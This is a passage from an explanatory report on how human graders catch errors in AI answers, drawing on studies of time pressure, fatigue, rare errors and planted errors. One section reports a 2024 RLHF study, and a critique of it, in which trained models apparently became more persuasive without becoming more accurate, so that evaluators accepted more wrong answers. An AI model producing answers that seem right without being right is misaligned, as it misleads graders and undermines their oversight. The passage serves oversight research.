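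OSVerify uses one AI agent to look for possible errors and another to decide whether each is real and how serious it is. Liu reports a test on 94 solutions to First Proof problems, using a deliberately weak model. With specially trained checking agents, the tool caught 62% of the invalid solutions while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. A majority vote among 16 ordinary AI verdicts caught 36% under the same limit.

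The answer keys that graders use can also be wrong. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems, written by experts, that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test models. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 AI-assisted review of 350 of these problems. Epoch AI revised 135 and removed another 12, so the review had found errors in 42% of them.

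This is only indirect evidence about how people grade AI answers, since the errors were in problems that people had written. But such errors affect grading directly, because a grader who relies on a faulty answer key will mark correct answers wrong.

Stump and colleagues had a similar experience with their set of 100 questions from 49 mathematicians. An AI review flagged 16 possible problems, which led to 12 mostly minor changes to question statements and the removal of three questions. During later testing, contributors corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Some contributors had already found mistakes in their own answers when the organisers required them to write out a full solution.

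### What formal checking leaves to the grader

When a proof is in Lean, the language Axiom used for the classification of finite simple groups, the grader doesn't have to look for a missing "almost" or decide whether a vague paragraph hides a gap. A false citation can't fill a gap either, because Lean requires a proof of the cited result unless someone has added it as an assumption.

The grader still has to decide whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Problem 2 from the first batch of First Proof shows how easily the two could differ. It asks whether a single function W can be chosen so that, for every object π in a certain family, some function V makes a particular integral finite and nonzero for all values of a number s. Compare these two statements, where ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all":

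∃W ∀π ∃V ∀s: the integral is finite and nonzero

∀π ∃W ∃V ∀s: the integral is finite and nonzero

In the first statement, one W works for every π, while the second is weaker because it lets W change with π. Lean would accept a valid proof of the second statement without flagging that it doesn't answer the question. This example is invented and doesn't describe what went wrong in OpenAI's proof.

In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It showed that solutions of a version of the equations with an added force can break down in finite time. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Liu reports that critics questioned whether the formal statement faithfully captured the informal one. To settle that question, someone has to compare the two statements and all the definitions they use, because checking the proof's steps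 can't show whether the statements match.

Checking what a formal proof claims to prove can be much less work than refereeing it. According to Liu, on 20 November 2026 the mathematician L. Alpöge announced a proof, found with the AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean and reportedly runs to about 17 million lines. No referee could read all of that, but the hypothesis can be stated in one sentence.

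Even when a formal proof exists, people may want to read an ordinary one to understand the argument or use its method elsewhere. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI had released with Lean proofs. No confirmed error in a main result remained. Two reviewers of one chapter found no error but disagreed about the exposition. One asked for minor revisions, while the other thought some passages were too compressed to verify and asked for major revisions.

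In another chapter, an early audit reported an error that wasn't there. The manuscript marked the probability of failure with a bar over a symbol, but software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar, leaving the symbol for the probability of success. The objection was valid for the altered formula. The Lean proof gave the auditors good reason to suspect their own reading, but they had to check the original page to find out what had gone wrong, and they then withdrew the objection.

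## How detection changes with the time spent on each item

The auditors who misread the PDF needed only a little more time to correct themselves, because they could recognise the missing bar when they went back to the original page. A grader who doesn't know that DNA replicates before meiosis begins could study the incorrect sentence for an hour without noticing the error. A simple model separates these two situations.

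### A curve for time and detection

Suppose a grader could eventually find a share A of the errors in a batch and would never recognise the rest, however long they looked. Suppose also that in any minute, they have the same chance of coming across each findable error they haven't yet found. The chance that they have found an error after time t is then:

P(found by time t) = A(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here e is about 2.718, and τ (the Greek letter tau) sets the pace. After a time τ, the grader has found about 63% of the errors they are able to find. Take a grader with A = 0.7 and τ = 10 minutes:

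| Time on the item | Found | Missed but findable | Never recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| 10 minutes | 44% | 26% | 30% |
| 20 minutes | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| 40 minutes | 69% | 1% | 30% |

More time per item lowers the values in the third column but doesn't change those in the fourth. Increasing the time from 10 to 20 minutes raises detection by 16 percentage points, but another 20 minutes adds only 8.

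Whether a grader would gain more from extra time or extra knowledge depends on how long they already spend on each item. Suppose training raised A from 0.7 to 0.85. A grader who spends 5 minutes on each item would find 33% of the errors after the training, but 44% if they doubled their time instead. A grader who already spends 20 minutes would find 73% after the training, but only 69% if they doubled their time.

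The model covers hits but not false alarms, and a grader who keeps looking may start objecting to things that are fine. It leaves out tiredness. It also treats A as fixed, although a grader who spends the extra time looking up a source may learn to recognise an error they would otherwise have missed. Looking things up can also mislead a grader, as Recchia and colleagues found.

### Radiologists at double speed

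Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues measured how long five radiologists normally took to report a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis (*The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies*, 2015). Each radiologist then read 12 randomly assigned scans at that speed and another 12, of similar difficulty, twice as fast.

The five radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 reports at normal speed and 16 at double speed. Four of them did worse at double speed. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.032), but that calculation treats the reports as independent, even though they came from only five people.

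This is the steep part of the curve, where reviewers given less time miss errors they could otherwise have found. The radiologists had shown that they could read such scans well, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain their extra misses. But a count of misses doesn't show whether they also raised fewer false alarms when hurrying, so some of the change could reflect a higher threshold for reporting a problem.

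Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with a more typical workload. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* describes a review by Muroff and Berlin, who found that much of the research on reading speed is similarly limited by small numbers of radiologists and scans. The evidence is also indirect, since no AI was involved.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

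*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how time pressure affects people who have AI advice. The 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images without AI and, at least two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI system's estimate beside them. In each round, they judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown. The researchers randomised which half came first and which set of images each person started with.

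The countdown created pressure but wasn't a strict limit. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that the image blurred after three quarters of the time, but people could still answer after the countdown ended. The researchers first calculated that seven seconds was enough to enter an estimate. Pilot participants found that too short, so the researchers chose ten seconds, the average time of the fastest pilot participant.

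| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Hurrying made people slightly less accurate when they worked alone. When they worked with the AI, the loss was smaller and not statistically significant. The AI might have protected them from the effects of hurrying, but the experiment was too small to establish that the two losses differed.

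Reliance measures how far a person moved from their first estimate towards the AI's:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Someone who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The rise from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown is statistically significant, but the measure counts any movement away from the first estimate, even movement away from the AI, so it could rise just because hurried estimates are more erratic. A regression that estimates the weight people gave to each source doesn't have this problem. In that regression, the weight on the AI's estimate also rose, from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight on the person's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

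Relying more on the AI when hurried can be sensible, because people's own judgements are less reliable when rushed, but it is a problem when the AI is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues measured this using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which a sample needs for one kind of DNA test. They counted how often people were on the correct side of the threshold when working alone but moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in about 7% of all AI-aided judgements, both with and without the countdown. The rate among judgements with wrong advice must be higher, because the total also includes judgements where the advice was right.

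The countdown therefore didn't make these reversals more common. Rosbach and colleagues think it made them more severe, because the average error in the reversed cases was 8 points larger. With only 19 cases in each condition and widely varying errors, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI reduced the average error, but it also looks less helpful when judgements are counted as right or wrong by the threshold. With the AI, people corrected 29 wrong judgements and abandoned 38 right ones. Some of these judgements would probably have crossed the threshold on a second look anyway, but the experiment can't show how many because nobody judged the images twice without AI.

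The earlier paper reports that people without a countdown were more inclined to follow wrong advice when it was close to their own mistaken estimate. Unexpectedly, the countdown weakened this link somewhat. This is probably not an improvement, because the likely reason is that hurried people relied on the AI more overall, whether or not it agreed with them.

Each step up in experience, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15, was associated with a fall in reliance of about 0.06, the same size as the rise under the countdown. Researchers can't randomly assign years of experience, so the comparison between experience levels is less secure than the one between hurried and unhurried judgements.

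### Telling people to slow down

Experiments that hurry people show the harm from having too little time, but not whether a grader who already works at a comfortable pace would do better by slowing down. Many studies can't be used to settle this because they compare fast thinking only with slow thinking, with no group working at its usual pace. If the slow group does better, hurrying may have hurt the fast group, reflection may have helped the slow group, or both.

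*Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) added a control group that worked at its own pace. Online participants received 12 problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. One describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and asks how likely various statements about her are. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but many people think she is.

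| Instruction | People | Typical time per problem | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the first answer that comes to mind | 240 | 25 seconds | 52.2% |
| Give your best answer (control) | 746 | 33 seconds | 58.9% |
| Reflect deeply before answering | 237 | 41 seconds | 61.6% |

Detection fell by 6.7 points with eight seconds less per item and rose by 2.7 points with eight seconds more. This fits the predicted curve, but the gain is doubtful. It reached statistical significance in only one of the main analyses, and disappeared when Lawson and colleagues adjusted for the slow group's slightly better knowledge of the rules behind the problems.

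They had measured that knowledge at least a day earlier with easier versions of each problem. In one, people judged whether a car was more likely to have Bluetooth speakers or to be green and have Bluetooth speakers, which tests the same rule as the Linda problem without the tempting stereotype. In the control group, people who got both easy versions right solved 68.5% of the matching hard problems, compared with 26.5% for those who got neither right.

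If the model is right, slowing down should mainly help people who know the rule, because the others can't recognize the errors. Lawson and colleagues saw no sign of this, possibly because slowing down helped too little for them to detect a difference between the groups. Hurrying seemed to do more harm to people who knew the rule, which fits the model, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.08).

Another group gave a quick answer to each problem and then a second one after reflecting. Their accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.1%, about the same as that of the control group, who worked at their own pace, so reflecting only made up for the accuracy lost by hurrying.

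This evidence is indirect, because the participants were solving puzzles rather than checking someone else's answer. The instruction to reflect was also a weak way to increase the time people spent. It added eight seconds and didn't tell them how to use the extra time. A grader redoing a calculation for an extra ten minutes is doing something quite different from a participant thinking a little longer about the Linda problem.

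### Time that reviewers choose for themselves

Peer review offers evidence on much longer periods. Black and colleagues (1998), in *What Makes a Good Reviewer and a Good Review for a General Medical Journal?*, found that reviews for the *BMJ* were better when reviewers had spent more time on them, up to three hours but not beyond. This suggests that extra time eventually stops helping, but the reviewers had decided for themselves how long to spend, so it would be rash to tell reviewers to stop at three hours.

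People may take longer because they are careful, because they are slow, or because the item is hard. Careful people would make extra time look more useful than it is, and hard items would make it look less useful. An invented example shows how strong the second effect can be. Suppose a grader could eventually find 70% of the errors in any item, with τ = 5 minutes for easy items and τ = 20 minutes for hard ones. The grader sensibly spends 10 minutes on each easy item and 20 on each hard one:

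Easy: 0.7 × (1 − e^(−10/5)) = 61%

Hard: 0.7 × (1 − e^(−20/20)) = 44%

Each extra minute of checking improves detection on both easy and hard items, and with 40 minutes on each hard item, detection there would also reach 61%. Plotting all items together would still suggest that longer checking makes graders worse, because graders spend more time on the hard items.

AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study of past radiology reports. CT scans with a discrepancy in the report had taken 25.8 minutes on average, and comparison scans without one had taken 25.0. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. Neither difference was significant. Rushing could still have caused some of the mistakes, because radiologists may have spent longer on difficult scans that also produced more errors, which would have hidden the effect in the averages. The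 samples were also small, and the study didn't account for interruptions.

The same problem affects research on code inspection, where guidelines often set a maximum number of lines per hour. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed data from developers learning a method that requires them to review their own work. Slower reviews removed a larger share of defects, even after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for differences in the developers' ability. The developers found more than half of the defects in their code when they reviewed 200 lines an hour or fewer. The adjustment for ability makes this better evidence than a plain correlation, but the developers still chose their own pace. A developer who took the exercise seriously that day may have both read more slowly and searched more thoroughly.

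Only random assignment can properly isolate the effect of review time. Sokolovskaya and colleagues randomly assigned scans to the two reading speeds, and Rosbach and colleagues randomised the order of the countdown and which images it applied to. Lawson and colleagues randomised the instruction to slow down but let people decide how long to spend, so their experiment measures the effect of the instruction rather than that of a fixed amount of extra time.

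Reviewers can also find more errors without spending longer. According to a summary by ASAPbio, which promotes openness in peer review, the training in Schroter and colleagues' trial did not change how long *BMJ* reviewers took, but trained reviewers at first found more major errors than untrained ones. This improvement was no longer apparent six months later. In terms of the model, the training may have raised A or shortened τ. It may also have lowered the reviewers' threshold for objecting, since they became more likely to recommend rejection.

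### Time limits and persuasive answers

People who grade AI answers often work under a time limit, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) became a well-known warning about what they can miss. The paper reports an experiment on whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of, teaches the model to be right or only to seem right.

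The study used two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge it. In the other, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

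The training used automatic substitutes for the evaluators' own verdicts: a model of how people had rated similar arguments, a model of general preferences between chatbot answers, and, for programs, whether the code passed two simple tests.

| Task and substitute for approval | Wrong answers passed, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
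| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had barely improved at the tasks, but evaluators accepted many more of their wrong answers. This was probably partly because evaluators had become more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. With the general preference model, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 23.5 points. Since roughly half of the answers were wrong, that alone should have added about 12 points to the overall error rate. The error rate rose by only 7.4 points, from 40.8% to 48.2%, so evaluators must also have rejected fewer correct answers.

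Less effort doesn't explain the extra misses. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after the training, averaging 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems with the training. The software had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer had enough information to answer the question, and the model that scored the answers was never given the passage. The model being trained couldn't learn to answer correctly under these conditions, so it isn't surprising that it learned to be persuasive.

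Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general preference model, with the full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the score no longer rose without a gain in accuracy. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately to make the design realistic, but the original paper didn't mention this. On balance, the criticism is convincing for the question task, and the 2024 result is now weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. The case is less clear for the programs, where the software cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions and the critique includes no corrected run.

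Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the experiment, and much of its result holds despite their criticism. Whatever made the answers persuasive, people who had a few minutes per answer accepted a large share of the wrong ones as correct, including 30% to 47% of those produced before the training.

Neither team tested whether longer review would have changed the result. Wen and colleagues kept the limits fixed throughout. More time would probably have helped with the questions. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so an evaluator with three minutes had to skim or search. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, which shows that careful readers could usually work them out, at least when they weren't reading a model's argument for the wrong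 one.

For the programs, time may have mattered less than the choice of tests. One faulty program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote for it, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. If the evaluator's tests had been as demanding as the benchmark's, the chance of passing four in a row would have been about 0.268⁴, or 1 in 200. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests, without large numbers or long strings of text. Another ten minutes of writing simple tests would probably have produced more passes without making the evaluator any less certain.

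## How fatigue and rare errors reduce detection

A grader who has enough time for each answer may still check the two-hundredth less well than the first. Attention can decline over a long session, and when errors are rare, the grader has little reason to expect one. Within a long answer, finding one error can also make the grader more likely to overlook the next. Tiredness explains only part of this, because rest won't make errors more common or make a grader keep reading after finding one. Almost all the evidence is indirect and comes from people watching radar, reading medical images or screening baggage.

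### Decline over a long session

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of the job, in which people watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported the occasional double jump. Their accuracy dropped steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

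*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews competing explanations for why vigilance declines during a task. One is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, so demanding tasks should produce the steepest decline. Another is that monotony lets the mind wander, so the decline should be steeper in undemanding tasks. Each explanation has some experimental support. In one study, performance fell when the task was very easy or very hard but not in between, which would reconcile the two explanations. Later studies haven't always reproduced this result.

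People may also become less willing to report a signal while remaining just as able to see it. Many vigilance studies can't test this because they report only hits. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one detailed analysis that linked the decline to lower sensitivity, a higher criterion for reporting a signal, and brief lapses of attention. Later studies using the same method confirmed only the higher criterion and the lapses.

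The best evidence from real work comes from *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024). The study analysed mammograms from more than a million women in England, read by 360 experts who chose their own pace and breaks.

| Mammograms read since last break | Women recalled for more tests | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
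| At the start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

The experts sped up and recalled fewer women, but the share of cancers they found didn't fall. Their d′ stayed about the same while their criterion rose. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that these experts initially recalled so many women with only slight signs of disease that they could become stricter without missing many more cancers.

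In a similar Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers detected also fell, by 5%. Graders can probably relax without missing many more errors if they start by querying every odd phrase, but not if they flag only blatant errors.

Graders who set their own pace are more like the mammogram readers than Mackworth's clock watchers. But experts can get a useful impression of a mammogram in a fraction of a second, and graders can't do that with a long argument.

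### Tiredness at the end of the day

A whole day's work seems to affect judgement differently. Krupinski and colleagues (2010) asked 20 radiologists and 20 trainees to look for fractures in 60 sets of bone X-rays, once before a day of clinical work and once after. According to *Fatigue in radiology*, their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852. Accuracy here is the chance that a reader finds a random fracture case more suspicious than a random healthy one.

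The drop suggests lower sensitivity, because the measure doesn't depend on where readers set their threshold. Assuming normal distributions with equal variance, d′ would have fallen from about 1.70 to 1.48. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* describes eye-tracking results showing that tired readers took longer to first look at the fractures. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* notes that trainees lost more accuracy than qualified radiologists. Expertise may therefore give some protection.

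Results from ordinary shifts are mixed. *Errors in Radiology* cites a study of trainees on twelve-hour night shifts, who made 29% of their errors in the last two hours. Those hours make up 17% of the shift, but the figure doesn't account for how many scans the trainees read in them. In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, Huhtanen and colleagues found no significant overall increase in errors on evening or night shifts, although trainees did worse at night.

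### Why people miss rare errors

Even a fresh and attentive searcher misses more targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota recount these results in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

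Experts can also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, readers missed 30% of a group of cancers during clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers in a set of cases where cancer was common. The readers presumably knew that the second set was a test, which may have made them more careful.

People miss more targets when targets are rare partly because they adopt a higher criterion, meaning they require more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Making targets rare raised the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. This estimate may be too high, since smaller studies found larger shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable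 data, but the direction of the shift is hardly in doubt. The shift was no smaller among professionals.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 10%, the hit rate fell from 58% to 40% and the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.4%. People missed more targets but were no worse at recognising them. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.3 at 50% and 2.4 at 10%, while reluctance to report a target (c) rose from about 0.9 to 1.5.

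People also miss rare targets because they stop looking sooner. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had people search noisy images for a letter T. People took an average of 13.5 seconds to decide that an image had no T when 4% of the images contained one, and 22.8 seconds when 44% did. A second experiment, with blurred discs as targets, found no such difference. However, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that forcing people to spend more time on a difficult search didn't reduce their misses.

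Boredom may link rarity to the vigilance decrement. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people disengage more often when there is little to find, and miss targets while distracted. If so, rarity could cause lapses from the start of a session.

A type of error can also be rare in a batch where errors in general are common. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Similarly, a grader who catches many arithmetic errors could still miss the one invented citation.

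### Whether this applies to graders of AI answers

Laboratory studies probably overstate the effect of rarity on graders, because participants in many of these studies learn after every item whether they were right, while most graders rarely find out. Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback made the shift in criterion much larger. Someone who hears "correct" after almost every "no" soon learns that "no" is the safe answer.

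Without feedback, the effect can disappear or reverse. In an experiment on recognising abnormal blood cells, both novices and experts who received feedback needed stronger evidence to call a cell abnormal when such cells were rare. Rarity did not significantly change the threshold of those who received no feedback. In simpler sorting tasks, people without feedback have widened their definition of a category as its members became rare. A grader who seldom sees a real error might start flagging clumsy wording as an error.

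Direct evidence would come from studies in which people review AI output at several error rates. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes much of the empirical research on overseeing AI as controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Such tasks often contain many errors. In the EduPanel experiment, for instance, the AI's scores were wrong in about a quarter of the cases analysed. The 44% detection rate might have been lower if the AI had been wrong in only one case in fifty.

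*Counting the Bandages* (2026) varies the error rate of AI drafts, but its reviewer is an AI model. The model checked briefs based on company accounts and could look up one line of the accounts at a time. Its instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes for each lookup and 10 hours for each missed error. Checking all nine lines therefore took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the drafts were wrong.

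The model checked more when the stated error rate was higher, though not in the exact pattern the theory predicted. This shows that a reviewer can check less when errors are rare simply because checking takes resources, but it isn't direct evidence about people.

### A batch of 1,000 answers

Suppose an AI system improves, so that 2% of its answers are wrong instead of 20%. An invented grader has a d′ of 2 throughout, but their criterion rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The hit rate then falls from 79% to 58%, and the false alarm rate from 11.5% to 3.6%. In a batch of 1,000 answers, that gives roughly:

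| | 20% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 20 |
| Caught | 158 | 12 |
| Missed | 42 | 8 |
| Share missed | 21% | 42% |
| Correct answers flagged | 92 | 35 |

The share missed is close to that in an example Wolfe gave from laboratory results (reported by WBUR, 2011). If 20 bags contained weapons, people would miss about four of them in a stack of 40 bags and eight or nine in a stack of 1,000.

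The grader now misses twice the share of errors but far fewer errors in total. The share of passed answers that are wrong falls from 5.6% to 0.9%. All of this improvement comes from the AI system, but someone who looks only at the final product would conclude that checking had improved.

The higher criterion may be reasonable. With the old one, the grader would have caught about four more errors in the second batch but flagged about 78 more correct answers. Graders can use signal detection theory to calculate the best criterion from the error rate and how bad each kind of mistake is. If each missed error could injure a patient, catching four more may be worth checking about 78 correct answers unnecessarily.

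### Stopping after the first error

Finding one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to report another, an effect they call satisfaction of search. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. Her mammogram showed that cancer clearly, but the readers overlooked a subtler sign in the left breast until a later CT scan revealed a second tumour.

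The term "satisfaction of search" implies that searchers stop once they are satisfied with what they have found. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that Berbaum and colleagues found evidence against this simple explanation. But in *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence of early stopping when people searched for faint faces hidden in pictures of natural scenes. Early stopping probably explains some of these misses but not all.

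The subsequent search miss effect may also be smaller than it looks. In *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) showed that the usual way of measuring it is biased. When they corrected the bias, they found no significant effect in two of their own datasets.

An invented example shows how such a bias could arise. Suppose a grader finds a subtle error in 50 of 100 answers, whether or not the answers also contain an obvious one. When both errors are present, the grader notices the subtle error first in 10 of those 50 answers. A researcher studying what happens after the grader finds the obvious error would exclude those 10, leaving 40 finds in 90 answers, or 44%. Detection would appear to drop by about six points, even though the obvious error had no effect.

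How much later errors matter depends on the grader's job. If an answer has three mistakes and the grader has an independent 60% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%, but the chance of finding all three is only 0.6³, or 22%. Stopping after the first mistake found doesn't change the 94%, so it does no harm if the grader only has to reject wrong answers. It matters a great deal if the grader corrects the answer and then approves it, or marks each step to provide training data.

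*Why we still miss breast cancers* recommends that radiologists survey the whole image systematically before focusing on the main finding. A grader could likewise note the first error, read to the end and only then start correcting. The corrected answer also needs a fresh check.

### Breaks and shorter batches

The evidence for breaks is strongest in laboratory tasks where people can't control the pace. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) cites a study in which airport screeners with a high workload detected 2% fewer prohibited items after ten minutes, with further losses as the shift went on. But Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe another airport study in which screeners who worked for 20 minutes detected the same share of simulated threats as those who could work for up to 60 minutes and take a break when they wanted.

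In breast screening, breaks partly reset the experts' criterion. After a break of at least 20 minutes, they again recalled more women but did not find a larger share of the cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend uninterrupted sessions whose length the experts choose. That seems reasonable for graders too, provided that someone checks whether they keep catching errors at the same rate. Krupinski's readers did worse after a full day's work, so this recommendation doesn't justify grading all day.

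The English data came from a trial of another remedy, in which two experts read each batch in opposite orders so that one read early the cases the other read late. This made no difference to cancer detection, as one would expect if detection wasn't falling during a session.

### Planted errors in the queue

In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe writes that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over the rarity effect, the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward can reduce the effect. Adding known errors to the work is a more direct approach because it makes errors more common, which rest and good intentions don't do.

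Many airports already do this with software that projects stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto 1% to 4% of passengers' bags and immediately tells screeners whether they caught one. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to Broadbent, who in 1964 discussed artificial signals for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tested a more intensive version. People searched 1,000 images of luggage without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. Among these, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images in which half had a target and people got feedback. The miss rate in the rare-target images fell to that of the bursts, but false alarms rose and d′ stayed about the same. Later studies of cytologists (who examine cells for disease) and airport screeners found that bursts did improve d′. The benefit fades within a few dozen images, so the bursts have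 to be repeated.

Chen and Howe compared the usual system, in which two people read every image, with one in which a single person read each image and planted targets spread throughout the work raised the target rate from 4% to 44%. With blurred discs that looked like tumours, the planted targets probably raised the hit rate, but they also nearly tripled false alarms, to about 20%. Sensitivity didn't improve, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their searchers were few and untrained, but the increase in false alarms is what a lower criterion would produce.

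Raising the error rate in the invented batch of 1,000 answers from 2% to 20% would take 225 extra wrong answers. If this restored the grader's old criterion, the grader would catch about four more real errors, but would also have to read 225 more answers and would raise 78 more false alarms on the original 1,000.

Planted errors also have to resemble the errors graders need to catch. In one of Wolfe's experiments, people became better at finding a rare tool when other tools appeared often. But seeing a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. So planting arithmetic slips would probably not prepare a grader to catch invented citations.

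### When planted errors look wrong

Even a planted error of the right kind can give misleading results if it doesn't look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 airport screeners rated 600 images containing planted threats and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and one image showed a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Screeners could learn to spot these oddities instead of weapons, and score well without getting better at finding real threats.

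Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, compared screeners' scores on planted threat images with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. The scores came from about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners who caught more planted threats also did better in the covert tests, so the scores were useful for comparing people. But the scores overstated how many real threats screeners would catch, because screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than for the planted images.

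The study can't show that planting threats improves detection, because it had no group that worked without them. It does show that assessing a screener took, on average, 125 planted threats to reach a basic standard of reliability and 481 to reach a high one. If a manager judged a grader on only ten planted errors, the result would mostly reflect luck.

Planted errors that are too easy to find could make graders less thorough. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* reports that people who find targets quickly also give up sooner when there is nothing to find. A grader who usually finds the planted error in the first paragraph may stop expecting errors in later ones.

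In text, an inserted error may be easier to detect because it creates an inconsistency. If someone changes one figure in a sound calculation, the next line no longer follows from it, and a grader can catch the change by comparing the two lines. A model that makes the same mistake while writing will often carry it through the rest of the calculation, so the later lines agree with it. The natural mistakes in FindTheFlaws avoid this problem, but people have already found all of them, so the collection probably leaves out the ones that are hardest to see.

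## What a payment per error does in signal detection theory

Planted errors lower a grader's threshold for flagging by making errors more common. Paying graders for each genuine error they flag can lower it even while errors stay rare, because a large enough payment makes flagging worthwhile when most flags are wrong. Signal detection theory gives the exact threshold that maximizes a paid grader's earnings, so an employer can work out which threshold a payment encourages before offering it.

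### The best threshold for a paid grader

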